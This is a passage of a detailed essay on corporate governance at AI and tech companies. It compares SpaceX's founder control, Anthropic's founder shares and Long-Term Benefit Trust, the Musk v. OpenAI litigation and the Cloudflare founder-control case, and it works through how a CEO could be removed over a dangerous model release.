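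Shareholders can't easily put a proposal to a vote either. They must have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the voting power for support. All the shareholders except Musk together have less than 18% of the voting power, so anyone with a proposal has to ask him.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholder influence. She exaggerated only slightly. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and the bylaws restrict shareholders' disputes with the company or its leaders but don't restrict action by regulators.

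These limits can protect a founder who takes the mission seriously. Shareholders generally sue over money, and a founder who turned down billions for the sake of safety would be an obvious target. The 3% threshold would stop most of those suits. It would also stop most suits over a reckless release that damaged the company, one of the few cases where shareholders and the public are likely to have the same interests.

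### Money without votes

Investors complained about SpaceX's terms but bought the shares anyway. Before the company published its prospectus, a group of investment officials wrote to object to the structure they expected. Fortune found that the prospectus published on May 20 contained every provision they had criticized. The offering closed on June 15 and raised about $85.7 billion. The buyers received just under 5% of the equity and about 1% of the votes.

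SpaceX's fundraising is the best evidence that founder control can solve the problem that troubled OpenAI's board. OpenAI took billions from one company that could threaten to withhold the next payment, whereas SpaceX raised far more from many shareholders who have few votes and no simple way to bargain together. A founder who can raise money like this doesn't have to accept a backer's views about which models to release. But very few founders could do it. Musk was selling a large, established business with rockets, satellites and government contracts, and the founder of a young AI laboratory may have nothing comparable to offer.

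Freedom from investors also doesn't make a founder indifferent to money. At the offering price, Musk's SpaceX shares were worth about $640 billion, excluding restricted shares. No other director or executive had nearly as much to gain from a profitable release. His restricted shares depend on a higher market value and, in one award, on building an enormous amount of computing capacity. In 2017, before they owned any of OpenAI's planned company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted that money was swaying them. Musk is also SpaceX's largest investor, whereas the argument for founder control treats the founder as someone who resists pressure from investors who want returns.

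### What Musk has said about his own removal

Musk himself has argued against making a founder impossible to remove. On a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, according to Mint, he said he wanted enough control to steer the company well, but not so much that nobody could throw him out "if I go crazy". At Tesla, a majority of the other shareholders could still outvote him. Less than a year later, SpaceX proposed a charter that would leave the decision to remove Musk to Musk himself.

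He could answer that the two companies are different, or that SpaceX's investors knew the terms when they bought. Neither answer helps the public, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model but never agreed to those terms. His statement also shows a weakness in the argument for founder control, which assumes that the founder will keep believing in the mission and stay fit to judge what it requires. If either assumption fails, SpaceX's shareholders and directors cannot correct the problem by voting.

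A founder's votes may eventually pass to someone else. In 2017, Musk alarmed Sam Altman by saying that control of OpenAI might pass to his children. SpaceX's charter lets Musk transfer Class B shares to family members or estate-planning trusts without losing the extra votes. Heirs didn't choose the mission, so the main reason for trusting a founder over an investor doesn't apply to them.

A time limit on founders' supervoting stock would deal with part of this. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to the lack of one at SpaceX in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It wants such stock to convert to one vote per share within seven years of a public offering unless each class of shares votes to extend the arrangement. The lack of a time limit matters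 in Musk's case because his co-founders at OpenAI doubted in 2017 that he would give up control once he had it.

If founder control expired seven years after SpaceX's offering, it would end in June 2033. A founder who had become reckless could do a great deal of damage before then. If the founder were instead holding back a dangerous model, investors would know in advance when that power ended and could wait until then.

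## The view that founders and an independent trust should share control: Anthropic

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders took a guaranteed majority of the general stockholder votes. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors.

Supporters of this arrangement don't expect investors to elect directors who put safety ahead of returns, and they don't think a founder should be able to replace any director who objects. So the Trust can change the people who supervise the CEO, and the founders can defeat a takeover or a stockholder revolt. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out most of the terms. Negi's *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and began trading on November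 19.

### Why Anthropic divided the power

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in September 2023, it based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits, such as pollution, that a transaction imposes on outsiders. A company's customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that reflect what they stand to lose, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Corporate law doesn't help the public much either, because stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who are often paid in stock. Anthropic concluded that these rules serve the public worse as externalities grow, and it expected those of AI to be larger than any before.

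Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. But nobody outside the company could replace directors who did this badly. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder", which could vote for directors but had no claim on profits. It intended the Trust for rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to spend time checking a model for catastrophic risks when a competitor was about to release its own, and didn't expect it to interfere in ordinary business.

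That argument supports a trust but gives the founders no special role. The case for the founders came later, with the plan to sell shares to the public. The Trust's stock carries no vote on most matters that go to stockholders, such as shareholder proposals, so buyers of the public shares would have decided them. Anthropic preferred to leave these decisions to its founders, whom its prospectus calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term.

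UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports another of the company's warnings, that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from stockholders) or an attempt to vote out directors. Anthropic had to present this to investors as a risk, but it is the main benefit for anyone who accepts the argument about externalities.

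All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which was governed differently. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports this history and says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

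Israel was right that the two structures differ. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. Anthropic's directors must weigh the stockholders' interests, and people outside the board elect them. But Anthropic's board could still dismiss its CEO suddenly. A majority of directors can normally do that in any Delaware corporation, and the Trust was due to choose a majority of Anthropic's board within four years.

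### How the Trust works

An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. It wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses and rebuild it as a trust with five members.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and three nonprofit leaders, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The founders could therefore influence the first selection through the board but have no formal vote on later ones. Short terms also let the trustees drop a colleague fairly quickly without proving misconduct.

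The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for neglecting them. Its aim is the same as the company's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance that aim responsibly against returns. Humanity can't sue them for failing, but according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Those stockholders would have more reason to complain that the trustees had cost them money than that they had been careless about safety.

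The Trust gained its power in stages. In 2023 Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds, and let the Trust elect a number of directors that would grow as set dates passed and the company reached certain funding totals. The Trust was to elect a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it delayed this because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and because it thought young companies work best when few people have to agree. On April 14, 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now a majority.

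Class T stock also entitles the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. This right doesn't let them veto those actions, but if they learn of a plan in time, they can replace directors who support it, which may be enough to stop it.

The trustees' power depends on how easily others can take it away. Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also wrote provisions it called "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Without such provisions, the trustees could probably have blocked any attempt to weaken their powers, because a charter amendment that harms the rights of one class of stock normally needs that class's approval. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats,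 since Anthropic expected to know more about the design's faults by then, and the stakes would be higher.

Fortune (2026), describing a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, called a shareholder supermajority's power to end the Trust's control a "kill switch". While Anthropic was private, the danger came mainly from its large investors. Amazon and Google had supplied most of the $7 billion it raised in the year to May 2024. Once Anthropic went public, an investor who thought the Trust was holding down profits could also buy enough voting shares to reach the supermajority, end the Trust's control, install new managers and sell at a higher price. The investor would only need to believe that other buyers would pay more for a company without the Trust, whatever the investor thought about AI safety.

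### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's charter now separates votes from money in five ways.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of general stockholder votes | No |
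| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the prospectus, that Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares. This addresses much of the earlier worry about their influence. But a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if an unrelated buyer acquires it, so Google could sell its stake to buyers who would have votes.

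Such a sale still wouldn't threaten the founders' control, because the single Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes. Its vote count rises and falls with everyone else's, so if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F gains about 1.004 billion votes. Founders with ordinary ten-vote stock need to keep about 9.1% of the equity to hold a majority, but Anthropic's founders could sell all their shares except the Class F share and still have 50.1% of the votes.

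The seven co-founders also hold Class A stock. Their stakes are nearly equal, at roughly 240 million shares each, and a companion article in Financial Express gives each of them 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, or 11.2% combined. If they all vote the same way, the founders have about 61.3% of the vote, and everybody else has 38.7%.

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, Founder LLC, whose first members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can direct it. Dario Amodei therefore needs three other founders to vote with him, unlike Musk, who can block his own dismissal at SpaceX by himself.

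Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. But Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that he isn't a member of Founder LLC and so has no say over its 50.1%.

If the founders can't assemble a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the Class A stockholders. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, so this rule matters mainly when one abstains or has left. If six founders split three to three, the public could decide, although the founders would still hold about a fifth of the Class A shares. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), written by a lawyer who takes companies public, calls it surprising that the drafters thought to give the public the deciding vote.

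The same article compares the seven versions of the prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. Anthropic submitted that version confidentially on June 1, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The press began to report on the plan for founder shares in September, for example in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic had therefore drafted, within about five months of the Trust gaining most of the board, a plan to give its founders most of the votes.

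The founders may be taking back some of what they had given away, or they may be responding to a new problem, since a company that is about to list can no longer choose its investors. The terms mostly support the second explanation, because Class F has no vote in the election of the directors chosen by the Trust, and the founders would have needed that vote most if they had wanted to neutralize the Trust. Class E makes self-interest harder to rule out, because it may give the founders another way to overcome the trustees.

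### Removing Anthropic's CEO

Suppose Anthropic's board has seven seats, like the board in the earlier example. The Trust elects four directors and Founder LLC elects the other three, including Dario Amodei. He orders a release that violates the mission, and the trustees want to remove him.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can't dismiss the CEO. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that, under the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can only speak to the directors and replace the ones they elect.

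They would probably start by telling the four Class T directors what worried them. If all four agreed, they could call a vote and dismiss Amodei by four to three. The directors could instead cancel the release and keep him, which might be easier.

If one of the four directors thought the model was safe, the vote would fail by three to four, and the trustees would have to replace that director. Because the Trust holds all the Class T stock, Delaware's default rules would let the trustees remove the director and name a successor on the same day by signing a written consent, unless the charter forbids written consents.

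Finding the successor could take longer than signing the paper. The trustees would need someone whose judgment they trusted and who was willing to join the board in the middle of a crisis. They could choose someone who already shared their concern, but they couldn't tell that person how to vote, because a director owes duties to the company and its stockholders and has to decide independently. Once the new director joined, the four directors could dismiss Amodei at a board meeting.

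In this example, the Trust needs all four Class T seats for a majority, and Mowshowitz describes one of them as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees couldn't freely replace the person in that seat, they could count on only three votes out of seven and would need the vote of a founder-elected director. A larger board would have the same problem if the Trust still held a bare majority. With five seats out of nine, it would have four dependable votes and need one more. An empty Class T seat would also leave the Trust without a majority, since three Class T directors could only tie with the three founder-elected directors, and a tied motion fails.

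After his dismissal, Amodei would still be a director and would keep his Class A stock, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. The Class T directors can't remove him from the board, and the Trust can't either if Founder LLC elected him. Four of the seven founders could remove him by voting the Class F share. Removing him from both positions would therefore require both the Trust's directors and a majority of the founders.

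The other founders couldn't dismiss him as CEO on their own either. If all six opposed him, they could replace him on the board and then have three directors on their side, but they would still need one Class T director for a majority.

### How the founders could respond

In the earlier example, the founder defeated four hostile directors by replacing them. Anthropic's founders can't do that with their 50.1%, because it doesn't count in the election or removal of Class T directors. The trustees therefore have less reason to keep their plans secret than Klaassen's fellow directors did, since a founder who heard about the vote a week early could lobby the directors but couldn't dismiss them before it took place.

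The founders could fill their three seats with loyal people and still lose by one vote. But they could make the company hard to run without them. Brown is chief compute officer, Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect, and Olah leads research on how the models work internally. A board that dismissed Amodei would need most of these four to stay.

The founders might also want the company to sue the trustees for misusing their power, since it can enforce the trust agreement. But the board decides whether the company sues, and the trustees' allies would now control the board. The founders would instead have to qualify as a group of long-standing stockholders and persuade a judge that the trustees had misunderstood their purpose. That looks difficult if the trustees had evidence of a dangerous release.

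Class E stock may be the more serious threat to the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He adds that employees receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that Class E disappears when Class F does.

If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's staff could influence only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders would have to persuade voting employees who might disagree with them. The Class E vote would restrain the founders as well as the trustees, since neither the founders nor the staff could overrule the Trust alone.

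How strong a restraint it would be depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but those who have pledged the most stock have the most votes, and early employees usually have the most stock to pledge. They may be very loyal to the founders. But they may also care about safety more than later arrivals do, and shareholders who have given stock away have less to gain from a higher price, so it isn't obvious which side they would take.

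Class F also changes the effect of any supermajority rule that counts general stockholder votes. If a decision needs two thirds of those votes, the founders, who already have 61.3%, need about 14% of the rest. If the threshold were 80%, they would need about 48% of the rest. Outside investors can't reach either threshold without the founders, because they have only 38.7% between them. Class F votes therefore protect the Trust from a hostile buyer, but they would also bring the founders closer than any other stockholder to overriding the Trust.

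The founders might also want to expel one of their own. Delaware law gives members of a limited liability company no general right to expel each other, so Founder LLC's own agreement would have to grant that power. Any four founders can already outvote a lone dissenter, so expulsion would matter more in a close dispute, where removing one person could turn a minority into a majority.

Dismissal might have a similar effect, because the votes in Founder LLC belong to "continuing" founders. If a founder has to work at Anthropic to count as continuing, the directors who dismissed Amodei from his job would also take away his vote. His supporters would then need four of the remaining six votes. With three, the decision would go to the Class A stockholders.

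### After the founders leave

Class F has no expiry date, but International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that it ends if enough founders leave. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When the transition ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The whole process takes about a year and a half.

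Investors have no known date when the founders' control will end, unlike under the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors wanted at SpaceX. That control could last for decades and become more concentrated as founders leave. When three founders remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes.

After Class F has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and directors will serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers. Public stockholders will fill the seats that Founder LLC used to fill, but only some of them in any one year. The Trust will still elect the majority of the board.

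At that point Anthropic will look more like the mission-board model. The founders will have no special votes, and the employees will have lost their Class E votes too, so the method Mowshowitz describes for overruling the Trust will no longer exist. But staggered terms could weaken the trustees in another way, because directors who serve such terms normally can't be removed without cause. Unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for Class T, the trustees would have to show misconduct or wait for a director's term to end, and replacing one who merely disagreed with them could take up to three years.

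Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because, as the MPower case showed, courts give directors of a PBC wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit.

### Criticisms of the Trust

Critics complained for years that outsiders couldn't check how strong the Trust was. Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned supermajorities but left out the percentages and the trust agreement. People who later studied the certificate of incorporation could see thresholds, but they didn't know who owned how much stock, so they couldn't tell whether two or three large investors could reach them. The public can't take much reassurance from a safeguard that depends on secret terms, even if those terms are good.

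Anthropic could reply that it called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. The public offering has also forced it to disclose far more, including the voting rights of each class of shares and the founders' holdings. These are real improvements, but they came three years after Anthropic began to describe the Trust as a reason for confidence in the company.

The pace of appointments has also drawn criticism. Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027, and it announced in April 2026 that the Trust had done so. Later that year, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston reviewed whether the Trust really elected a majority, and his answer was "Kinda". The announced majority came well before the deadline, but an early majority is useful only if the trustees can replace each of its members. And for more than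 two and a half years after announcing the Trust, Anthropic was developing powerful models while the Trust's directors could still be outvoted.

Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the Trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees' backgrounds partly support this. Only Christiano came from an organization devoted to AI safety, although Matheny knew a good deal about national security. The directors have similar backgrounds, and the two members of the board's safety and risk committee come from pharmaceuticals and government.

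A defender can point out that the trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. Somebody who has run a large health charity may be better at choosing directors than a machine learning researcher, and the founders already supply technical knowledge. This is a reasonable division of work in normal times, but in a dispute over a release, the trustees may have to question the founders' judgment. Trustees who can't assess the evidence will need advice from experts who don't work for the CEO, and they will need to know that something is wrong early enough to ask for it.

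A less familiar problem is that Anthropic requires its trustees to have no financial stake in the company, but doesn't require the same of the directors who would vote on dismissing the CEO. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held stock units worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and another director, Chris Liddell, proposed to buy $3 million. Hastings can't take back money he has given to a charitable fund, and $780,000 is probably not much to him. But directors who own shares could lose money by dismissing a popular CEO.

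The founders have much more at stake. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the offering price. They also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the Trust can elect a majority of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees don't have to elect anyone she recommends, but her recommendations may carry weight because she runs the company day to day and they serve part-time.

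## The view that founders should answer to shareholders, courts and attorneys general

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the Trust, who elect their own successors, and the Trust now chooses most of the board. At SpaceX, nobody can remove Musk unless he agrees. Critics of such arrangements say a company shouldn't choose the people who judge it. They want outside stockholders, donors and public officials to be able to enforce a founder's promises in court.

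### The case for outside enforcement

A company can profit from announcing a mission long before doing anything to fulfil it. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed in his suit against OpenAI, Musk (2026) argued that donors gave money, engineers committed their careers and the public provided tax benefits because of what OpenAI's founders had promised. OpenAI disputes that it owed him anything, but the point applies to any company that uses a mission to recruit or raise money. If only people chosen by the founders can decide whether the company has kept its promise, the founders can abandon it and still keep the benefits it brought them.

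A court can also order people to testify and hand over documents. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, whereas Musk's lawsuit made public Brockman's private notes about wanting Musk out.

People who hold this view disagree about who should hold founders to account. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and the Council of Institutional Investors, who all criticized the terms at SpaceX, mainly want shareholders to have more power. So do the pension funds that have sued Meta over a plan to preserve its founder's control. Others want enforcement on the public's behalf. Twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's suit in April 2025, in a brief that Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed. Specialists in charity law look to state attorneys general, though often with little confidence. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz pointed to regulators' depleted budgets, and Musk's filing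 cites a 2023 article by Morgan Wahler on the "insufficiencies" of relying on attorneys general.

Shareholders and the public can want opposite things. Many shareholders would be pleased if a founder ordered a release that would earn them $10 billion but expose everyone else to a serious risk. Cancelling the release would make the public safer but give shareholders a reason to sue.

### Suits by stockholders for breach of duty

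When a founder takes too much money from a company, the company suffers the loss, so the claim belongs to it and the board decides whether to sue. A stockholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf (a "derivative" suit) only after showing that the board couldn't have made that decision impartially.

Shareholders have a hard time showing that directors depend on a founder, even when the founder controls the votes. Jeff Green, the co-founder and CEO of the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, held a majority of the votes in 2021 when the board awarded him stock options worth up to $5.2 billion. Shareholders argued that four of the directors depended on him. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal In Trade Desk Derivative Suit* reports that the Court of Chancery agreed about only one, the chief technology officer, who had worked under Green since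 2007 and earned most of his income from the job. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit in November 2025.

Delaware's legislature made some of these suits harder that year. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court had held that a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder escaped a full fairness review only if disinterested directors and a majority of disinterested stockholders both approved it. Under the amended section 144, either approval is enough unless the controlling stockholder is taking the company private, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains. In other deals, a controlling founder can therefore skip the stockholder vote if a committee of disinterested directors approves.

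A stockholder who wins a lawsuit can usually get money for the company or an order blocking a transaction. Winning would not by itself remove a founder from the board, but a stockholder who proved that the founder had cheated the company could then use that judgment to seek removal under the strict conditions of section 225(c). The founder could still remain CEO, because that section covers only directors.

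### Suits to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

A PBC's stockholders can also sue directors for failing to meet their balancing duty. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Going public therefore makes a PBC much easier to sue. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, so an early employee who thought the board had ignored the mission might qualify alone. OpenAI Group is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation in Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each held more than a quarter of the company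 in October 2025, so either could meet the threshold. The Foundation can also replace the directors without going to court.

A stockholder who meets the threshold can sue, but must then overcome section 365(b), which protected the directors in the MPower case. A board that read a safety report, discussed it and approved the release anyway would probably win. If the board lost, the natural remedy would be an order against the decision, but the balancing duty does not entitle the plaintiff to have the founder removed.

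### Attorneys general and charities

A charity has no stockholders, and the people it is meant to help are usually too numerous and scattered to oversee it. State attorneys general oversee it on their behalf. They can investigate a charity and ask a court to correct a breach of its purpose, and the court has broader powers in these cases than in most stockholder suits.

Musk's lawyers cited California cases of intervention in nonprofits in a filing that asked for the same treatment of Altman. In 2018, after a jury found against the Wounded Warriors Support Group and other nonprofits, a court removed directors and appointed a receiver, who runs an organization under the court's supervision. In 2013, directors of Help Hospitalized Veterans left under a settlement. An independent overseer monitored the J. Paul Getty Trust after financial misconduct by its head. The lawyers were arguing for one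 side, so these are the most favorable examples they could find. They show that removal is possible, but it would be harder to persuade a court to remove a director who had taken nothing and merely misjudged a model's risks.

An attorney general is the outsider best placed to remove a founder from a mission body, but only if that body is a charity. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but Anthropic and SpaceX are not, so a state official who objected to one of their releases would have to use some other law. Even at OpenAI, removing Altman from the Foundation's board would not by itself end his job as CEO of OpenAI Group. The court would have to order that separately, or the remaining Foundation directors would have to replace enough of OpenAI Group's board for it to dismiss him.

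An attorney general also has to be willing to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI in April 2025, and he and Delaware's attorney general instead negotiated terms for the company's restructuring.

### Musk v. OpenAI

That left Musk to bring the case himself, as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court on August 5.

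Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of Musk's claims, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, in May 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that two claims remained against the OpenAI defendants when the trial began. The first was breach of charitable trust, which means using property given for a charitable purpose for something else. The second was unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that would be unfair for someone to keep. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI commit the breach.

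He did ask the court to remove his co-founders. His filing of April 7, 2026, listed five orders he would seek if he won:

1. OpenAI must honor its founding commitments to safety, open research and broad benefit.
2. Altman must leave the nonprofit's board, and he and Brockman must leave their posts at the for-profit company.
3. Altman and Brockman must give the charity their equity and other personal gains.
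4. Everyone else who profited improperly, including Microsoft, must do the same.
5. OpenAI must undo its conversion and restructuring.

As much as $150 billion was at stake in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), though Musk sought none of it for himself.

The first order would have changed OpenAI's governance at least as much as the second. Musk wanted the court to keep authority over any future product release that touched on the commitments, and to punish violations as contempt. This would have given a federal judge a lasting say over OpenAI's models and required the judge to decide what "safety-first" development means in practice. That seems about as strong as outside enforcement could be, and it would have demanded a great deal of a judge with no training in AI.

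OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. Defense lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that Microsoft had examined OpenAI closely before investing and had never found any conditions. The defense also argued that Musk had waited too long to sue. A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that the cut-off dates, counting back from August 2024, were August 2021 and August 2022.

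OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk had complained publicly about OpenAI and Microsoft since at least 2020. He testified that he did not understand how far the company had changed until 2023, the year of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Gonzalez Rogers had let this question go to trial because, as Daily Journal explains, Musk's timeline would have put the breach within the three-year window.

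After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18 to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she accepted its verdict at once. She had been hearing arguments about remedies when the verdict arrived.

Jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission, because the verdict form directed them to skip that question if they found Musk's claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case. They also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, or the claim against Microsoft, both described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said afterwards that the jurors had found Musk's account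 to be "stories, not facts". Musk said that the only question was when his former partners had looted the charity. Both men overstated what the jury had decided. Altman remained in his posts, and no court has ruled on whether he broke his promises.

The case shows that a time limit suits this kind of dispute badly, because a company seldom abandons its mission on a particular day. OpenAI added a for-profit arm, then a large investor, then a bigger deal with the same investor, and each step looked like a modest extension of the last. A donor who sues over the first step has little evidence of a betrayal, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. Donors who suspect a founder should probably sue early, even though their case will be weaker.

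It also shows that a private suit on this scale is likely to come from a rich rival. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in February 2025 OpenAI rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit he said he was protecting. His motives don't make his legal argument wrong. But ordinary donors can rarely afford years of litigation against a company this rich, and a rival who can afford it may care more about hurting the company than about restoring its mission.

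Musk promised to appeal. He ordinarily can't do so until the whole case ends, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so on May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 10, according to Mondaq's commentary, the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His chances look poor because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quotes Reuters on the judge's view that the timing was a question of fact. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the entire dispute. If mediation succeeds, a court may never decide the question about OpenAI's mission.

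### Founders who seek more control after going public

Stockholders have recently had more success in court than Musk, challenging founders' attempts to protect their control after selling shares to the public. Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, co-founders of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, held shares with ten votes each. Their combined voting power had fallen from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2026 as they sold stock and the company issued more. At that rate, they would have lost their majority by December.

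Cloudflare proposed separating its founders' voting power from their economic stake. The founders would exchange each ten-vote share for an ordinary share with one vote and a preferred share with nine votes and almost no economic value. The company would then give every holder of an ordinary share a new share with no vote. The founders could sell the new shares without losing any votes, and selling an ordinary share would lose them only one of the original ten. Investors alleged in the first two suits that the founders could have kept control with as little as 2% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). Rutz's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* (2026) reports that Cloudflare defended the plan as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged.

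A committee of three directors approved the plan after 18 meetings, which should have protected it under the new section 144. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* describes what the stockholders' lawyers found when they obtained the committee's records. The committee's bankers had noted a need to "figure out the narrative". One member had used an AI chatbot to research only the benefits of founder control. Members, founders and allied directors had exchanged auto-deleting messages, some of which disappeared within a day, although they had been warned to expect a lawsuit. When one proposal fell short of what Prince wanted, he sent a series of angry texts and threatened to resign.

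On October 16, 2026, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the plan until trial. He rejected every argument the stockholders made about the wording of section 144, but found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. He also reasoned that a delay would do little harm and that nobody could unwind the plan once it took effect. A plaintiff trying to stop the release of a dangerous model could likewise argue that a delay would do little harm and that the release could not be undone, but would still have to identify a duty that the directors had probably breached.

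Laster's order may be overturned on appeal. On November 3 the Court of Chancery certified an appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court on how judges should assess directors' good faith, according to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026). In July, Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, said the case could determine whether courts keep their traditional oversight of deals that entrench founders (Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul’s blind spots* (2026)).

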